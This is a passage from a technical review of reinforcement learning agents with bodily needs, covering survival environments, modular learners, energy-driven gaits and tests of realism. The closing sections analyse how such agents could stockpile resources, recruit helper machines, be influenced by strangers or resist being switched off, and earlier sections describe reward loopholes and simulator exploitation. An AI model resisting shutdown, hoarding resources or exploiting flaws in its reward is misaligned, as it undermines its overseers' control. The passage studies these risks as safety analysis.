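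One rule that works is to fill the current store completely before leaving, unless the other store has fallen close to the 20 units that the walk will use. This is similar to using separate thresholds to start and stop charging. McFarland and Spier's rule, which depends on the cues an agent senses as well as its deficits, can have a similar effect because the cue for food is strongest where the agent is already eating.

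A learning agent has to discover this persistence. When the discount factor γ is 0.9, a drink at the end of a 20-step walk counts only 0.12 times as much as a drink now, so the agent has little reason to set out before its water runs very low. When γ is 0.99, the drink counts 0.82 times as much. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) computes the best behaviour for agents penalised for both unmet needs and movement. When resources are sparse, these agents plan ahead, for example by stocking up.

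A designer can easily detect dithering in a log by counting how often the agent changes its destination before arriving and comparing the length of its visits with the shortest sustainable visit.

### Survival environments

Several research groups use ready-made games to train agents with needs. Crafter is a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, in which the agent has levels of health, food, water and energy. The agent loses health when any of the other three runs out, and dies when its health reaches zero. Craftax is a much faster version with more content. In Neural MMO, many agents share one map and compete for its food and water.

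These games differ in whether they reward survival. Crafter gives a reward of 1 the first time in an episode that the agent unlocks each of 22 achievements, such as making a pickaxe. It also adds 0.1 for each health point regained and subtracts 0.1 for each one lost. Full health is 9 points, so dying directly reduces the reward by at most 0.9, less than the agent gets for one achievement. The first drink in an episode counts as an achievement, but later drinks help mainly by keeping the agent alive to unlock others. Crafter's standard score measures how often an agent unlocks each achievement, so an agent with a higher score doesn't necessarily live longer. Studies that use Crafter to examine needs should also report how long agents live and how much of that time each level is close to zero.

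Smaller worlds make it easier to see why an agent succeeds or fails. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) used a grid with four resources, each concentrated around its own spot. In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) built AffectWorld, a 6-by-6 grid with two food tiles and two water tiles.

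| Environment | Needs | What the agent aims for | What ends an episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | Health, food, water, energy | New achievements, and a little for health | Zero health or a time limit |
| Craftax | The same, plus mana for casting spells | New achievements, and a little for health | Zero health or a time limit |
| Neural MMO, original version | Health, food, water | Staying alive | Zero health |
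| Grid of Dulberg and colleagues | Four separate stores | A fall in drive | Only the end of the run, after 30,000 steps |
| Four-legged animal of Yoshida and colleagues | Two nutrients | A fall in drive, with small penalties for tilt and torque | A nutrient out of range, or 60,000 steps |
| AffectWorld | Hunger, thirst, suffocation | Body readings close to full | Zero food or water, or 60 steps |

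Needs compete more when stores run down quickly relative to the time it takes to travel between resources. In Dulberg and colleagues' grid, each store loses 0.004 units per step, and one step at the centre of a resource adds at least 0.16, enough for 40 steps. Walking past all four centres also takes about 40 steps, so an agent could switch constantly without harm. In AffectWorld, a full store of food or water lasts five steps, so an agent has almost no time to explore, and the best policy may be to stay where food and water are close together.

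### Preparing the body for training

Ashby's homeostat searched for workable settings at random. Yoshida's *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment* (2018) explains that nobody could scale up the homeostat because of this, and replaces the random search with learning that aims to maximise the probability of surviving many steps. Such learning works only if the policy can observe the agent's needs.

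In the nutrition study by Yoshida and colleagues, the policy receives 69 numbers at each step. Twenty-seven describe the animal's posture and movement, 40 give the distance to the nearest ball of each colour in 20 directions, and only two describe its nutrient levels. A designer should put such inputs on a common scale, because a charge between 0 and 1 can have almost no influence next to a temperature between 20 and 86. To check whether a trained agent uses its internal readings, a designer can place it in the same spot many times and vary only its internal state. If it walks to the charger whether it is low on charge or too hot, it isn't using the readings.

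Training episodes should begin with different combinations of needs. If both stores always start full and drain together, the agent rarely experiences a full store of one and an empty store of the other. Yoshida and colleagues start each nutrient at a random level within one sixth of a unit of its set point, and the agent dies if a level gets one full unit away. Early in training, the agent often starves and so passes through every level of shortage. Once it forages well, it seldom gets far from the set point, so wider starting ranges would give it more practice at recovering from severe shortages. The designer should leave out cases where no action can save the agent, such as starting it at the food source with only 10 units of water when the water is 20 steps away.

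### Resets or one continuous life

Resets let an agent die thousands of times and learn from each death, but they also free it from the consequences of its mistakes. For example, an agent that has emptied every patch near its home starts again with all of them full.

In a continuous life, the effects of an agent's earlier actions stay with it. Dulberg and colleagues' agents learned during a single run of 30,000 steps, starting with all four stores at 0.5 and set points of 5. Nothing in their grid could kill an agent, so the run tests how well it balances its needs, not whether it survives. A simulator with death needs some way to continue afterwards, which can create a loophole. Suppose an agent dies at a drive of 10 and restarts at a drive of 1. If the program rewards the fall in drive across the restart, the agent gets 9 points for dying. A milder version of this occurs when a technician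 carries an empty robot to its charger and the robot gets a reward for the charge. The robot may then learn to run its battery flat far from the charger, because the technician will carry it back.

The two approaches also suit different stages of training. Yoshida and colleagues suggest first training an agent to move and forage in a general environment, then letting a single agent continue to learn in a new one, still rewarded for regulating its body. A physical robot would have to do something like this, since it can't learn to walk by repeatedly running out of energy. It would still need a fixed reserve rule to protect it as it tries new actions during the second stage.

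### One network or one learner per need

A designer can train an agent with several needs by using one network with a combined reward or by giving each need its own learner. Dulberg and colleagues compared these approaches using two agents with four needs and the same total number of adjustable parameters. The first agent had a single network, and its reward was the fall in a drive that combined all four needs. The modular agent had four smaller networks, each rewarded only for its own need. All the networks took the nearby resources and all four internal levels as input. For every possible move, the modular agent added up the values its four networks predicted, and it chose the move with the highest total.

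The modular agent needed almost no deliberate exploration. With only 1 per cent of its moves random from the start, it did as well as or better than the best single network. The single network did better the longer it spent choosing many of its moves at random, up to 10,000 steps. Dulberg and colleagues explain that actions that benefit one learner also serve as exploration for another. While the hunger learner has the most influence and leads the agent to food, the thirst learner gains experience of places it would not have chosen.

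They also tested a sudden change by fixing one internal level at 20, far above its set point of 5, halfway through the run. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady, but with the single network they drifted and did not clearly recover.

This result is harder to interpret because the two agents had different reward formulas. The single network's drive used the exponents n = 4 and m = 2, and with only one need it reduces to the squared deviation. Each separate learner had one need, so its reward was the fall in that need's squared deviation. The table shows what each agent earns for making up one unit when one store is 4 units short and another is 2 units short.

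| One unit added to | Single network | Separate learners, added together |
|---|---|---|
| The store that is 4 short | 6.6 | 7 |
| The store that is 2 short | 0.5 | 3 |

The difference becomes extreme when one level is stuck at 20, 15 units from its set point, because that need then dominates the combined drive under the paper's formula. Reducing another deficit from 2 to 1 then earns the single network a reward of about 0.03, compared with 3 if that deficit were its only unmet need. The single network may have lost control of the other needs because it received almost no reward for meeting them. An experiment to isolate the effect of separate learners would have to give the single network the sum of the four separate rewards.

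Both agents used a discount factor of 0.5, the value at which the single network did best. At that value, a reward ten steps away counts about a thousandth as much as an immediate one, so neither agent could plan a trip across the grid. Separate learners may help less when an agent looks further ahead.

A larger study by the same group, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023), reports similar advantages in various simulated environments. Modular agents explored without being told to, coped with changing environments, and still regulated their bodies well as the number of needs grew. The last finding matters most for robots, because with ten levels per need, two needs give 100 possible combinations and six give a million.

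Adding up separate predictions can also paralyse an agent. In standard Q-learning, the method Dulberg and colleagues used, each learner assumes that it will choose every later action itself. Consider a robot at a junction of three corridors, with a charger, a cool room and a parts store each five steps away. If the three needs are equally urgent and γ is 0.9, a step into one corridor brings one resource closer and takes the robot further from the other two:

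0.9⁴ + 0.9⁶ + 0.9⁶ ≈ 1.72

Standing still leaves all three at five steps:

0.9⁵ + 0.9⁵ + 0.9⁵ ≈ 1.77

Standing still has the higher total, so the robot stays at the junction while all its needs grow. Each learner's prediction assumes that the robot will take that learner's preferred action on the next step, but the robot stands still again. This happens at such a junction whenever γ is above 0.5. Dulberg and colleagues' agents could not get stuck in exactly this way, because their only actions were moves. A designer can prevent the problem by training each learner to predict what follows from the action the whole agent actually takes next. Standing still forever then has a value of zero for all three learners.

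### Remembering which action worked

An agent can observe its internal state perfectly and still lack information about where to find what it needs. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation* (Yoshida, 2025) studies this problem with a very small task. The agent has an energy level that falls by 0.05 per step, and it dies if the level moves more than 1 unit from its set point. At each step it can rest or try one of three options, only one of which holds food. That option provides food 90 per cent of the time, and the food raises energy by 0.12. The food has a 1 per cent chance of moving at each step.

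An agent that chooses among the three options at random gets food on 30 per cent of steps, but it needs food on about 42 per cent to replace the energy it uses. It therefore has to keep track of which option has the food. Even that option fails one time in ten, so if the agent has just been eating there, a single failure means only about a 9 per cent chance that the food has moved. The chance rises to about 53 per cent after two failures in a row and about 92 per cent after three.

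Yoshida gave the agent a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, and let it observe its energy level and its last action. The agent could tell whether that action had brought food because its energy rose by 0.07 if it had and fell by 0.05 if it hadn't. Yoshida froze the network's weights during tests, so the agent could adapt only through the network's memory. In an example run, the agent followed the food from one option to another and kept its energy under control. On average it survived longer than an agent that observed only its energy level. That agent could survive only while the food happened to stay in one place.

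Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning, because slow training produces a network that can adapt quickly without further training. In practice, the observations should include the agent's last action. Giving the network the last four energy readings instead of one also improved the results. An agent that received the reward directly learned most efficiently and soon survived for the full 2,000 steps. The experiment has only one need and no travel, so it shows how an agent can notice that a food source has failed, but not how it should search for another while it is also getting thirstier.

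### Attending to the most pressing need

Sensors are imperfect, and an agent with many needs may not be able to monitor all of them closely. Grimbly and colleagues asked whether an agent survives longer if it focuses its sensing on the need that seems most urgent.

Grimbly and colleagues' agent uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience. An active inference agent uses a model of its body and surroundings to predict what it would observe under each possible plan, and favors plans whose predicted observations are close to the ones it prefers, rather than learning from rewards. This agent prefers to observe that its stores are full. It knows in advance how its body changes, learns what its observations mean, and compares plans three steps long.

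The two approaches differ less here than their names might lead you to expect. Active inference usually also favours plans that reduce uncertainty, but Grimbly and colleagues switched that part off. Their agent scored each plan only by how well its predicted readings matched the preferred ones, and this score works much like a reward in a three-step planner.

The agent has four internal senses, for hunger, thirst, suffocation and a dummy signal that never changes. The precision of a sense is the probability that its reading is correct. A uniform agent has a precision of 0.65 on all four. An attentive agent has 0.90 on the need it believes is most urgent and about 0.57 on each of the other three, so the precisions add up to 2.60 for both agents. Across 11 layouts, with 32 runs of 100 episodes on each, the attentive agent survived all 60 steps in 41.4 per cent of episodes, compared with 19.9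 per cent for the uniform agent.

That doubling depends on the choice of layouts. On the five easiest, the attentive agent survived 70 per cent of the time, 29 percentage points more than the uniform one. On layouts of medium difficulty, the uniform agent never survived. On the hardest, no agent survived, apparently because one resource lay six squares from the start and a full store lasts only five steps. Grimbly and colleagues recommend looking at the difference in percentage points instead of the ratio, which is sensible here.

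Precision affects more than the accuracy of the readings, because the planner scores predicted readings. If a reading is often wrong, a full store and an empty one produce more similar predictions, and the difference between them counts for less. With a precision of κ and six possible levels, the planner in effect multiplies the importance of a need by:

κ − (1 − κ) ÷ 5

This gives 0.88 for the attended need and 0.48 for the others, compared with 0.58 for every need in the uniform agent, so attention also makes the urgent need about 1.8 times as important in planning as an unattended one. When Grimbly and colleagues withheld the sharper signal from the planner, survival fell by 20 percentage points, which fits this explanation. A reinforcement learning designer could try to get a similar effect without changing the sensors by using a drive that gives large deficits more weight. Grimbly and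 colleagues say the natural next experiment is a comparison with reweighted preferences.

A control that gave extra precision to the least needed sense did worse than the uniform agent, and they conclude that precision has to go where the need is. The control is less informative than it seems, because the dummy signal always has a need of zero. It would usually have received the extra precision, leaving all three real needs with less than the uniform agent gave them. The average precision on hunger in that control was 0.586, close to the minimum of 0.567, which suggests this happened.

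After the same number of observations, the uniform agent had learned to interpret its hunger signal with an accuracy of only 0.30, compared with 0.52 for the control, even though its readings were more precise. The uniform agent may therefore have differed from the others in some way besides how its sensing was divided, and that difference could account for part of the doubling.

The value of switching attention also depends on the task. On easy layouts, where hunger was usually the main problem, an agent that always attended to hunger did as well as one that switched. In a setting where hunger and thirst alternated, switching raised survival by 23.5 percentage points. When food tiles could become poisonous, the switching agent's advantage over the uniform agent shrank from 34 points to 4 as the changes became more frequent, because both agents usually died when changes were frequent.

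### Behaviour that no one rewarded directly

An agent rewarded only for regulating its body has to learn everything else as a means to that end. For example, it learns to walk because it must move to find food. In their review, Yoshida and colleagues report this in simulations where agents controlled their joints directly, some using camera images as input. The main study, *Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis* (2024), covers regulating both temperature and nutrients. In an earlier version of the work, they also describe adaptive behaviour that emerged from low-level motor control, without separately designed skills for walking or steering.

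The nutrition study shows that an agent's body affects the behaviour it learns. Each animal controlled eight joints 20 times a second. When the two nutrients were separate, it learned to choose the colour of food that supplied the one it lacked. When its metabolism converted any excess of one nutrient into the other, it ate both colours, but only when it was short of both nutrients. It approached food at almost regular intervals and rested in between. This makes sense because conversion turns two needs into nearly one, so either colour helps and the animal can rest between meals instead of balancing one need against the other. The penalties for tilting and torque probably also encouraged the resting.

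Crafter allows more complicated behaviour. *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* describes an agent that learned there, from the state of its body alone, to find food and water, attack enemies and build shelters. A reward for regulating hunger directly encourages eating, but building a shelter takes several steps that satisfy no need at the time. The shelter helps later by protecting the agent from attack while it sleeps to regain energy. To test whether the agent builds for protection, a designer could remove the enemies and retrain it. If it still surrounded itself with blocks before sleeping, protection would not be the explanation.

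### Several needs on a physical robot

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulation. In *Development of the adaptive agent for homeostasis*, a report to a Japanese research funder, Yoshida (2024) claims the world's first demonstration of behaviour emerging from homeostasis on a real robot. The robot's policy used physical measurements from inside its body as its internal state. The study is a 2024 preprint by Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi, *Synthesising integrated robot behaviour through reinforcement learning for homeostasis*, and Yoshida and colleagues' review cites it as proof that the approach works in real-world systems. It supports the claim that such training is possible on hardware, but one demonstration by the method's own developers can't show how often it works or whether it does better than a few well-chosen thresholds.

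Other robots have managed motor heat or battery charge, but none of the following had to learn which of several needs to meet first. Ségas and colleagues' Go2 and Qian and colleagues' A1 walked far longer because their training took motor heat into account, but a person or a planned route determined where they went. Notomista and Egerstedt's wheeled robots left their work to recharge, but this behavior came from a hand-written filter.

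Each animal in the nutrition study trained for 500 rounds of 300,000 steps, or 150 million steps. At 20 steps per second, a physical robot would have to move continuously for 87 days to collect as much experience, not counting the time to recharge it, repair it and stand it back up. Most of the learning will therefore have to happen in simulation, and the battery, heat and wear must be simulated accurately enough for the priorities learned there to still be right on a real robot.

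## Testing whether the behaviour is more realistic

The claim that bodily needs make behaviour more realistic requires three tests, because "realistic" can mean that a robot moves like an animal, that its behaviour works outside simulation, or that it can keep operating over time. A robot that moves like an animal in simulation can still fall over in the laboratory, and one that walks well there can overheat within 20 minutes.

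| Sense of "realistic" | Evidence needed | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Like an animal | Animal measurements chosen before training, such as the order in which the feet land | Agents trained without the need match the animals equally well |
| True to the hardware | The same policy on a real robot, with measured speed, power and temperature | The advantage seen in simulation disappears |
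| Workable over a long deployment | Runs that last until an empty battery, heat, a fall or a person ends them | The robot needs help as often as before |

Some evidence on the first test comes from agents' decisions, such as when the patch-foraging agents stayed longer in each patch if travel between patches took longer. Most of the evidence comes from walking robots trained with a penalty on energy use. Their simulators had no battery that could run out, so the results concern the energy used for movement, not the need to recharge.

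### Gaits that change with speed

A gait is the pattern in which the feet land. Horses walk at low speeds, trot at medium speeds and gallop at high speeds, and biologists have explained the changes by energy use. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, tested whether a robot trained to save energy would develop such gaits without anyone programming them. They used the Unitree A1, a 12 kg quadruped, and this reward:

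reward = 20v* − 20|v − v*| − (sideways speed)² − (turning rate)² − 0.04 × power

v is the forward speed and v* is the target speed. The first term is a bonus for every step the robot stays upright. Power means mechanical power only and excludes motor heat.

The bonus prevents standing still from being the best policy. When the robot is motionless, the first two terms cancel and the reward is about 0. When it moves at the target speed, it gets a reward of 20v* − 0.04 × power, which is positive if it uses less than 500 joules per metre. The finished gaits used 31 to 91 joules per metre in simulation, so the energy term mainly affected which gait the robot learned. Even so, the robot learned to stand still before it learned to walk.

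The group trained a separate policy for each of three speeds, with the same weights. They compared the robot with animals using the Froude number, which is speed squared divided by the product of gravitational acceleration and hip height. Animals of similar shape but different size tend to use the same gait at the same Froude number.

| Target speed | Gait that appeared | Energy per metre | Froude number, A1 | Sheep | Horses | Dogs |
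|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | Walk: feet land one at a time | 31 J | 0.059 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 m/s | Trot: feet land in diagonal pairs | 41 J | 0.316 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 m/s | Bounce: all four feet land together | 91 J | 1.110 | 1.10 | 1.70 | 1.73 |

A conventional controller with hand-set versions of these gaits used 87, 77 and 94 joules per metre. On the real A1, the feet landed in the same order as in simulation. Without the energy term, the simulated robot tapped its feet rapidly at every speed, and in one case it fell after 4 seconds. Even with the energy term, all ten runs trained on flat ground instead of slightly bumpy ground produced tilted, unstable gaits.

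The match with sheep is weaker evidence than it appears in the table. A Froude number depends on speed and hip height, not on gait, so a robot tapping its feet at the same speed would have matched sheep just as well. The animals' Froude numbers also correspond to the speeds at which they change gait, while the robot's correspond to the speeds at which the group tested it. At the highest setting, the real robot ran at 1.71 metres per second instead of the intended 1.5, at which its Froude number would have been about 0.85.

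A stronger test is to raise the speed gradually and record the speeds at which the gait changes. When Fu and colleagues trained one policy for all speeds, it learned only to walk and trot. They got all three gaits from a single policy by first training it to copy three specialised policies, so the speeds at which it changes gait partly reflect the speeds they had picked for those policies.

### Energy per metre as a reward

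A power penalty is hard to use over a range of speeds because power rises steeply with speed. Between the A1's slowest and fastest gaits, power rose twelvefold, from about 11 to 131 watts, while energy per metre only tripled. A penalty weight that is right for walking may therefore be far too high for running.

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, divided power by speed so that one policy could learn all speeds. Their energy reward is:

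energy reward = exp(−power ÷ (1000 × forward speed + 500 × turning rate))

When the robot moves straight ahead, the fraction is the energy per metre divided by 1000. A gait that uses 100 joules per metre gets an energy reward of 0.90, and one that uses 200 gets 0.82. The reward for following the commanded speed, exp(−error² ÷ 0.25), also lies between 0 and 1. The program multiplies the energy reward by a weight α and adds it to the speed reward.

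If both rewards are on the same scale, a designer can work out before training how much speed error a given energy saving would offset. With α at 1, halving energy use from 200 to 100 joules per metre adds 0.09 points, which offsets a speed error of about 0.15 metres per second. A weight of 1 is therefore too high if that error is unacceptable.

Liang and colleagues compared four values of the energy weight α on a simulated Unitree Go1. With α at 0, the robot bounced at every speed, and with α at 0.5 it still used much more energy per metre than with α at 1. With α at 1.5, it stopped moving when the commanded speed exceeded 1.9 metres per second. One likely reason is that the speed reward is almost flat far from the commanded speed. A motionless robot told to move at 2 metres per second gains only 0.02 points by speeding up to 1 metre per second. The designer should therefore start with an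 energy weight close to that of the speed reward, then check both energy use and actual speed at every commanded speed.

With α at 1, a real Go1 robot changed gait as its commanded speed rose from 0 to 2.5 metres per second. Its feet landed one at a time up to about 0.4 metres per second and in diagonal pairs above that. From about 1.7 metres per second, it trotted with all four feet briefly off the ground. The reward contained no gait terms, but it included penalties for collisions, jerky commands and a tilted body. Liang and colleagues found that the energy term alone was usually insufficient.

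### Similar robots, different gaits

These two results agree at low and medium speeds but conflict at 1.5 metres per second, where the A1 bounces and the Go1 trots. On the Go1, bouncing was the wasteful gait that appeared without the energy reward. The slow walks may also differ. The A1 sets down each hind foot just before the front foot on the same side, as a horse does, but the stated order for the Go1 is front left, front right, rear left, rear right.

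The Go2 behaved differently again when Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *LoComposition*, trained it on rough ground with a reward for following commands and a penalty on mechanical power. It trotted at every speed and never switched to a slow walk. They suggest that this may be because the power penalty wasn't divided by distance. The studies also differ on braking, since Fu and colleagues' formula, as written, credits the robot for braking energy and the other two penalise it. "Minimising energy" therefore doesn't predict a particular gait until the designer specifies which energy to count and whether to penalise it per second or per metre.

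Kordos and colleagues' study is nonetheless the best evidence that an energy penalty can change a gait. They trained 12 policies with the penalty and 12 without, and kept everything else the same. The penalty changed the robot's gait from a bound to a trot and reduced its mechanical cost of transport by 76 per cent, from 1.18 to 0.28. However, the trotting robot could not handle terrain quite as difficult as the bounding robot could.

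### Comparison with human walking

Humanoid robots allow a more detailed comparison because biologists have measured how much work each human joint does. In *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) trained a simulated Unitree G1 with an energy-saving curriculum. Early in training, they tilted gravity by up to 5 degrees, as if the robot were walking downhill, and penalised the energy that its joints put into the movement. They then withdrew both the tilt and the penalty. In a separate comparison, they also rewarded the robot for resembling recorded human walking. The table shows each leg joint's share of the positive work, which is work that adds energy to the movement.

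| Training | Ankle | Knee | Hip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 5% | 31% | 64% |
| With the energy-saving curriculum | 5% | 34% | 61% |
| With human motion data | 11% | 17% | 72% |
| With both | 11% | 20% | 68% |
| Humans | 40–50% | 14–17% | 40–50% |

Motion data brought the knee's share close to the human one. The curriculum did not, but it cut energy use by about 4 per cent in this experiment and by 7 to 15 per cent in one on forward walking. Human ankles get some of their power from stretched tendons, which the robot lacks, so the robot's most efficient gait may not be a human one, and a difference from an animal isn't necessarily a fault when the goal is efficiency.

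Appearance is also a poor guide to efficiency. Choi and colleagues found it hard to tell by eye whether the real G1 was walking with a policy trained with the curriculum or without it. But when both policies had also trained on motion data, the one with the curriculum used 16 per cent less mechanical energy per metre when walking forward.

### Did the designer choose the gait?

If a designer adjusts the energy weight until the robot trots, the experiment shows that some energy penalty can produce a trot, not that saving energy generally leads to one. Fu and colleagues partly avoid this problem because they used the same weights at all three speeds and got three different gaits. Kordos and colleagues chose the strongest weight they tested that still let the robot cross difficult terrain, so they selected it by task performance rather than gait. They then trained two other simulated quadrupeds,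 Spot and ANYmal C, changing the weight only in proportion to the robot's mass. Both learned to trot, which is hard to explain by tuning.

Other constraints may produce the same gait. In Fu and colleagues' training, torque, foot slip, joint speed and abrupt changes in command all fell along with energy use, although the reward penalised none of them directly. Penalising one of these instead might have worked as well. Wang, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards*, rewarded a robot for passively absorbing impacts and reduced its cost of transport by up to 32 per cent. Which constraint produced the gait is very important to the claim that an energy need produces natural movement, though not to someone who only needs a good gait.

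Designers can also reward a particular gait directly. *Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) uses separate reward terms for walking, running and standing to make a humanoid move like a person. In *Energy-Efficient Gait Adaptation via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), the lower of two control levels is rewarded for following a commanded step frequency and foot timing, with no added energy term. Neither design can show that a natural gait emerges from saving energy, even if the resulting gait is efficient.

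An energy penalty can produce unnatural movement when other constraints are missing. Peri, Perincherry and colleagues (2025), in *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control*, used total torque as a stand-in for battery current. One of their simulated quadrupeds walked on two legs and dragged the others. For the real robot, they added a reward for resembling the manufacturer's controller. When Kordos and colleagues removed the limits on torque, joint speed and posture, the robot exploited errors in the simulator, exceeded those limits in 53 per cent of steps, and had a cost of transport of 1.53, more than five times as high as with the limits.

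The right strength for an energy penalty also depends on the task. In Peri and colleagues' experiments, a penalty weight that worked when a simulated dog was walking made it crawl when it should have run. In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried penalty weights across three orders of magnitude on BRUCE, a 70 cm humanoid. Low weights saved no energy, and high ones made the robot fall.

Both groups offer a way to avoid the weight. Huang and colleagues set a limit of 60 joules for 24 seconds of walking at 0.1 metres per second, or 2.5 watts. They still had to search for the lowest workable limit, but a limit in joules is easier to interpret than a weight. Peri and colleagues compute one change to the policy that would raise the task reward and another that would save energy. They then remove from the second any part that would affect the task reward:

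energy change used = g_E − ((g_R · g_E) ÷ (g_R · g_R)) × g_R

Here g_R and g_E are the gradients for the task and for energy, the directions in which each objective would change the policy's parameters. The method preserves task performance only when each change to the policy is small, because the gradients shift as the policy changes. In simulation, it reduced total torque by 64 per cent on average with little loss of task reward.

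None of these methods prevents an individual joint from overheating, so a designer may also need to add a penalty on the hottest motor, as Ségas and colleagues did.

### What real robots have shown

Savings from simulation have generally shrunk on hardware. On a flat floor at 1 metre per second, Kordos and colleagues' real Go2 had a cost of transport of 0.73 with the energy penalty and 1.49 without it, a saving of 51 per cent, compared with 76 per cent in simulation. The penalty also helped on a course with two platforms and a ramp, where the robot succeeded in four of five attempts with it and in none without it. The robot trained without the penalty bounded, spending about a quarter of its time in the air, which left little room for timing errors. When the group delayed commands by 20 milliseconds in simulation, the bounding robot's speed error nearly tripled, while that of the robot trained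 with the penalty, which trotted, rose by about a third.

These costs of transport are calculated from joint sensor readings and leave out the robot's electronics. The simulated values of 1.18 and 0.28 correspond to about 185 and 44 watts for a 16 kg robot moving at 1 metre per second. Adding the 44 watts that the Go2 draws when idle to both figures reduces the saving from 76 to 62 per cent, before counting motor heat.

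Peri and colleagues measured the current from a real Go2's battery. At a walking speed of 0.5 metres per second, the current was 5.65 with their method, 6.46 with the manufacturer's controller and 7.04 with a hand-tuned torque penalty. The paper gives these figures in milliamperes, but a robot of this size must draw amperes. The hand-tuned policy had performed about as well as theirs in simulation, so its higher consumption showed up only in the hardware test. The policy without any energy term made large jumps and failed to complete the walk.

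There is much less evidence on endurance. Peri and colleagues measured standing for 20 seconds and walking over 3.66 metres, too briefly for a motor to warm up noticeably. Choi and colleagues' hardware results cover 38 walks totalling 258 metres and about six and a half minutes. Even if none of those walks ended in a fall, the results could not rule out a fall every two or three minutes. As a rule of thumb, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a robot fails less than once in 100 hours takes about 300 hours without a failure. Ségas and colleagues' full-battery walks lasted nearly three hours, which is closer to a deployment test, but they tested a thermal reward.

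### A fair protocol

The basic test compares policies trained with and without the energy penalty, using the same robot, terrain, actuator limits and amount of training. The designer should tune both versions equally hard, since any addition looks good against an untuned control. A third group should replace the energy penalty with a different one of about the same strength, such as a penalty on impacts. If all three groups trot, neither penalty explains the gait. If both penalised groups trot and the control group bounds instead, the trot may not depend on energy in particular.

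Before training, the designer should fix the weights, the animal measurements and the definition of each gait. One fair way to choose a weight is to set it on one robot or at one speed and then test it on others. If the designer tries several weights, the report should give the gait each one produced, because a trot that appears over a tenfold range of weights is more convincing than one that appears at a single value. Foot contacts are a better measure of gait than an observer's impression. On flat ground, for example, the diagonal feet of Kordos and colleagues' trotting robot were on the ground together 81 per cent of the time.

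Energy comparisons also require policies to perform the task equally well. If a robot saves energy by walking slower than commanded, its energy per metre isn't directly comparable. Choi and colleagues sort test runs by the speed the robot actually reached, average the energy within each narrow band of speeds, and give every band equal weight. Their policies trained on motion data walked more slowly than the others, and this correction raised the measured saving from 8 to 12 per cent. Runs in which the robot gets stuck need a separate count, because leaving them out can hide frequent failures.

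Each version needs several training runs from different random starting points, called seeds. Suppose all the runs with the penalty trot and none of the others do. If the penalty made no difference, the chance of this split would be 1 in 20 with three runs of each version and 1 in 252 with five. Testing one trained policy repeatedly can't replace these runs, because it shows only how consistent that policy is.

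Finally, the designer should run several policies of each kind on a real robot and record the battery's voltage and current and each motor's temperature. Each run should start with the same battery charge and cool motors, and continue until the robot stops. If the penalised robot moves more like the animal but doesn't travel further or need less help, the constraint has passed the first test but failed the third.

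## Testing whether the behaviour is more controllable

Bodily needs could make it easier or harder to interrupt an agent, to command it when a need is pressing, and to get it to stop once it has enough of a resource. They could make control easier because the agent can satisfy a need and stop, or harder because an agent that has to keep itself running may lose something when an operator switches it off. The overall effect depends on the objective and sometimes on how strong the agent's needs are at that moment.

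### A reason to stop

The main argument that needs make behaviour more controllable is that a need has an upper limit. A robot that earns a point for every unit of charge it collects has no reason to stop, but one with a set point of 80 per cent loses reward if it continues to 90. In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, a working paper on safety tests for learning agents, Pihlakas (2025) argues that bounded objectives lower the stakes and so weaken the incentive for extreme actions. A robot at 79 per cent gains very little by reaching 80, so it has little reason to push past a person to get to the charger.

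When a robot has several needs, each can also limit how far it pursues the others. Suppose a robot's drive is the sum of its squared deviations, its charge is 1 unit short and its motors are 4 units too hot. If finishing the charge in a warm room heats the motors by one more unit, the full battery removes 1 from the drive but the heat adds 9, so the robot does better to leave with its battery not quite full.

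However, a need limits only the quantity being measured. The parcel robot's set point applies to the charge in its battery, not to the number of spare batteries in a cupboard or the number of parcels. An agent that is unsure of holding its set point can therefore have a reason to stockpile. Suppose a robot loses 10 points if it is stranded, and the chance of this is 10 per cent without a spare battery. If each spare cuts the remaining chance to a tenth, the first saves 0.9 points on average, the second 0.09 and the third 0.009. A robot that loses 0.05 points for each battery it fetches stops at two. If it loses nothing by fetching, it keeps adding spares, because each one makes being stranded slightly less likely.

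The agent might also avoid the penalty by setting up another machine to collect batteries for it. Defenders of bounded goals reply that the helper's side effects on the agent's other needs would still count against the agent. That is true only if the designer included those side effects in the agent's objective.

### Limits that someone else holds

Whoever controls the charger can limit how long a robot runs, whether or not the agent values charge. If the operator locks the charger, a loaded Go2 stops after at most 174 minutes of walking. Adding a drive for charge to the agent's reward doesn't strengthen this limit, because the limit comes from the lock. It may even weaken it, because an agent that values charge has a reason to look for another socket even when there are no parcels left to carry, while an agent that values only parcels has that reason only when there is work.

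A locked charger is also a poor emergency stop, because a Go2 that lies down with its electronics on can last more than nine hours on a full battery. And anyone who can offer charge can use it to influence the robot, including a stranger who wants the robot to do something its owner would forbid.

### Why a need might make an agent resist

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an AI system with almost any goal would try to preserve itself, since it can't achieve the goal once someone has switched it off. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues showed mathematically that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions favour keeping options open, which an agent can't do once it is switched off. On this view an agent doesn't need a drive for survival to resist being switched off, and giving it one could only make matters worse.

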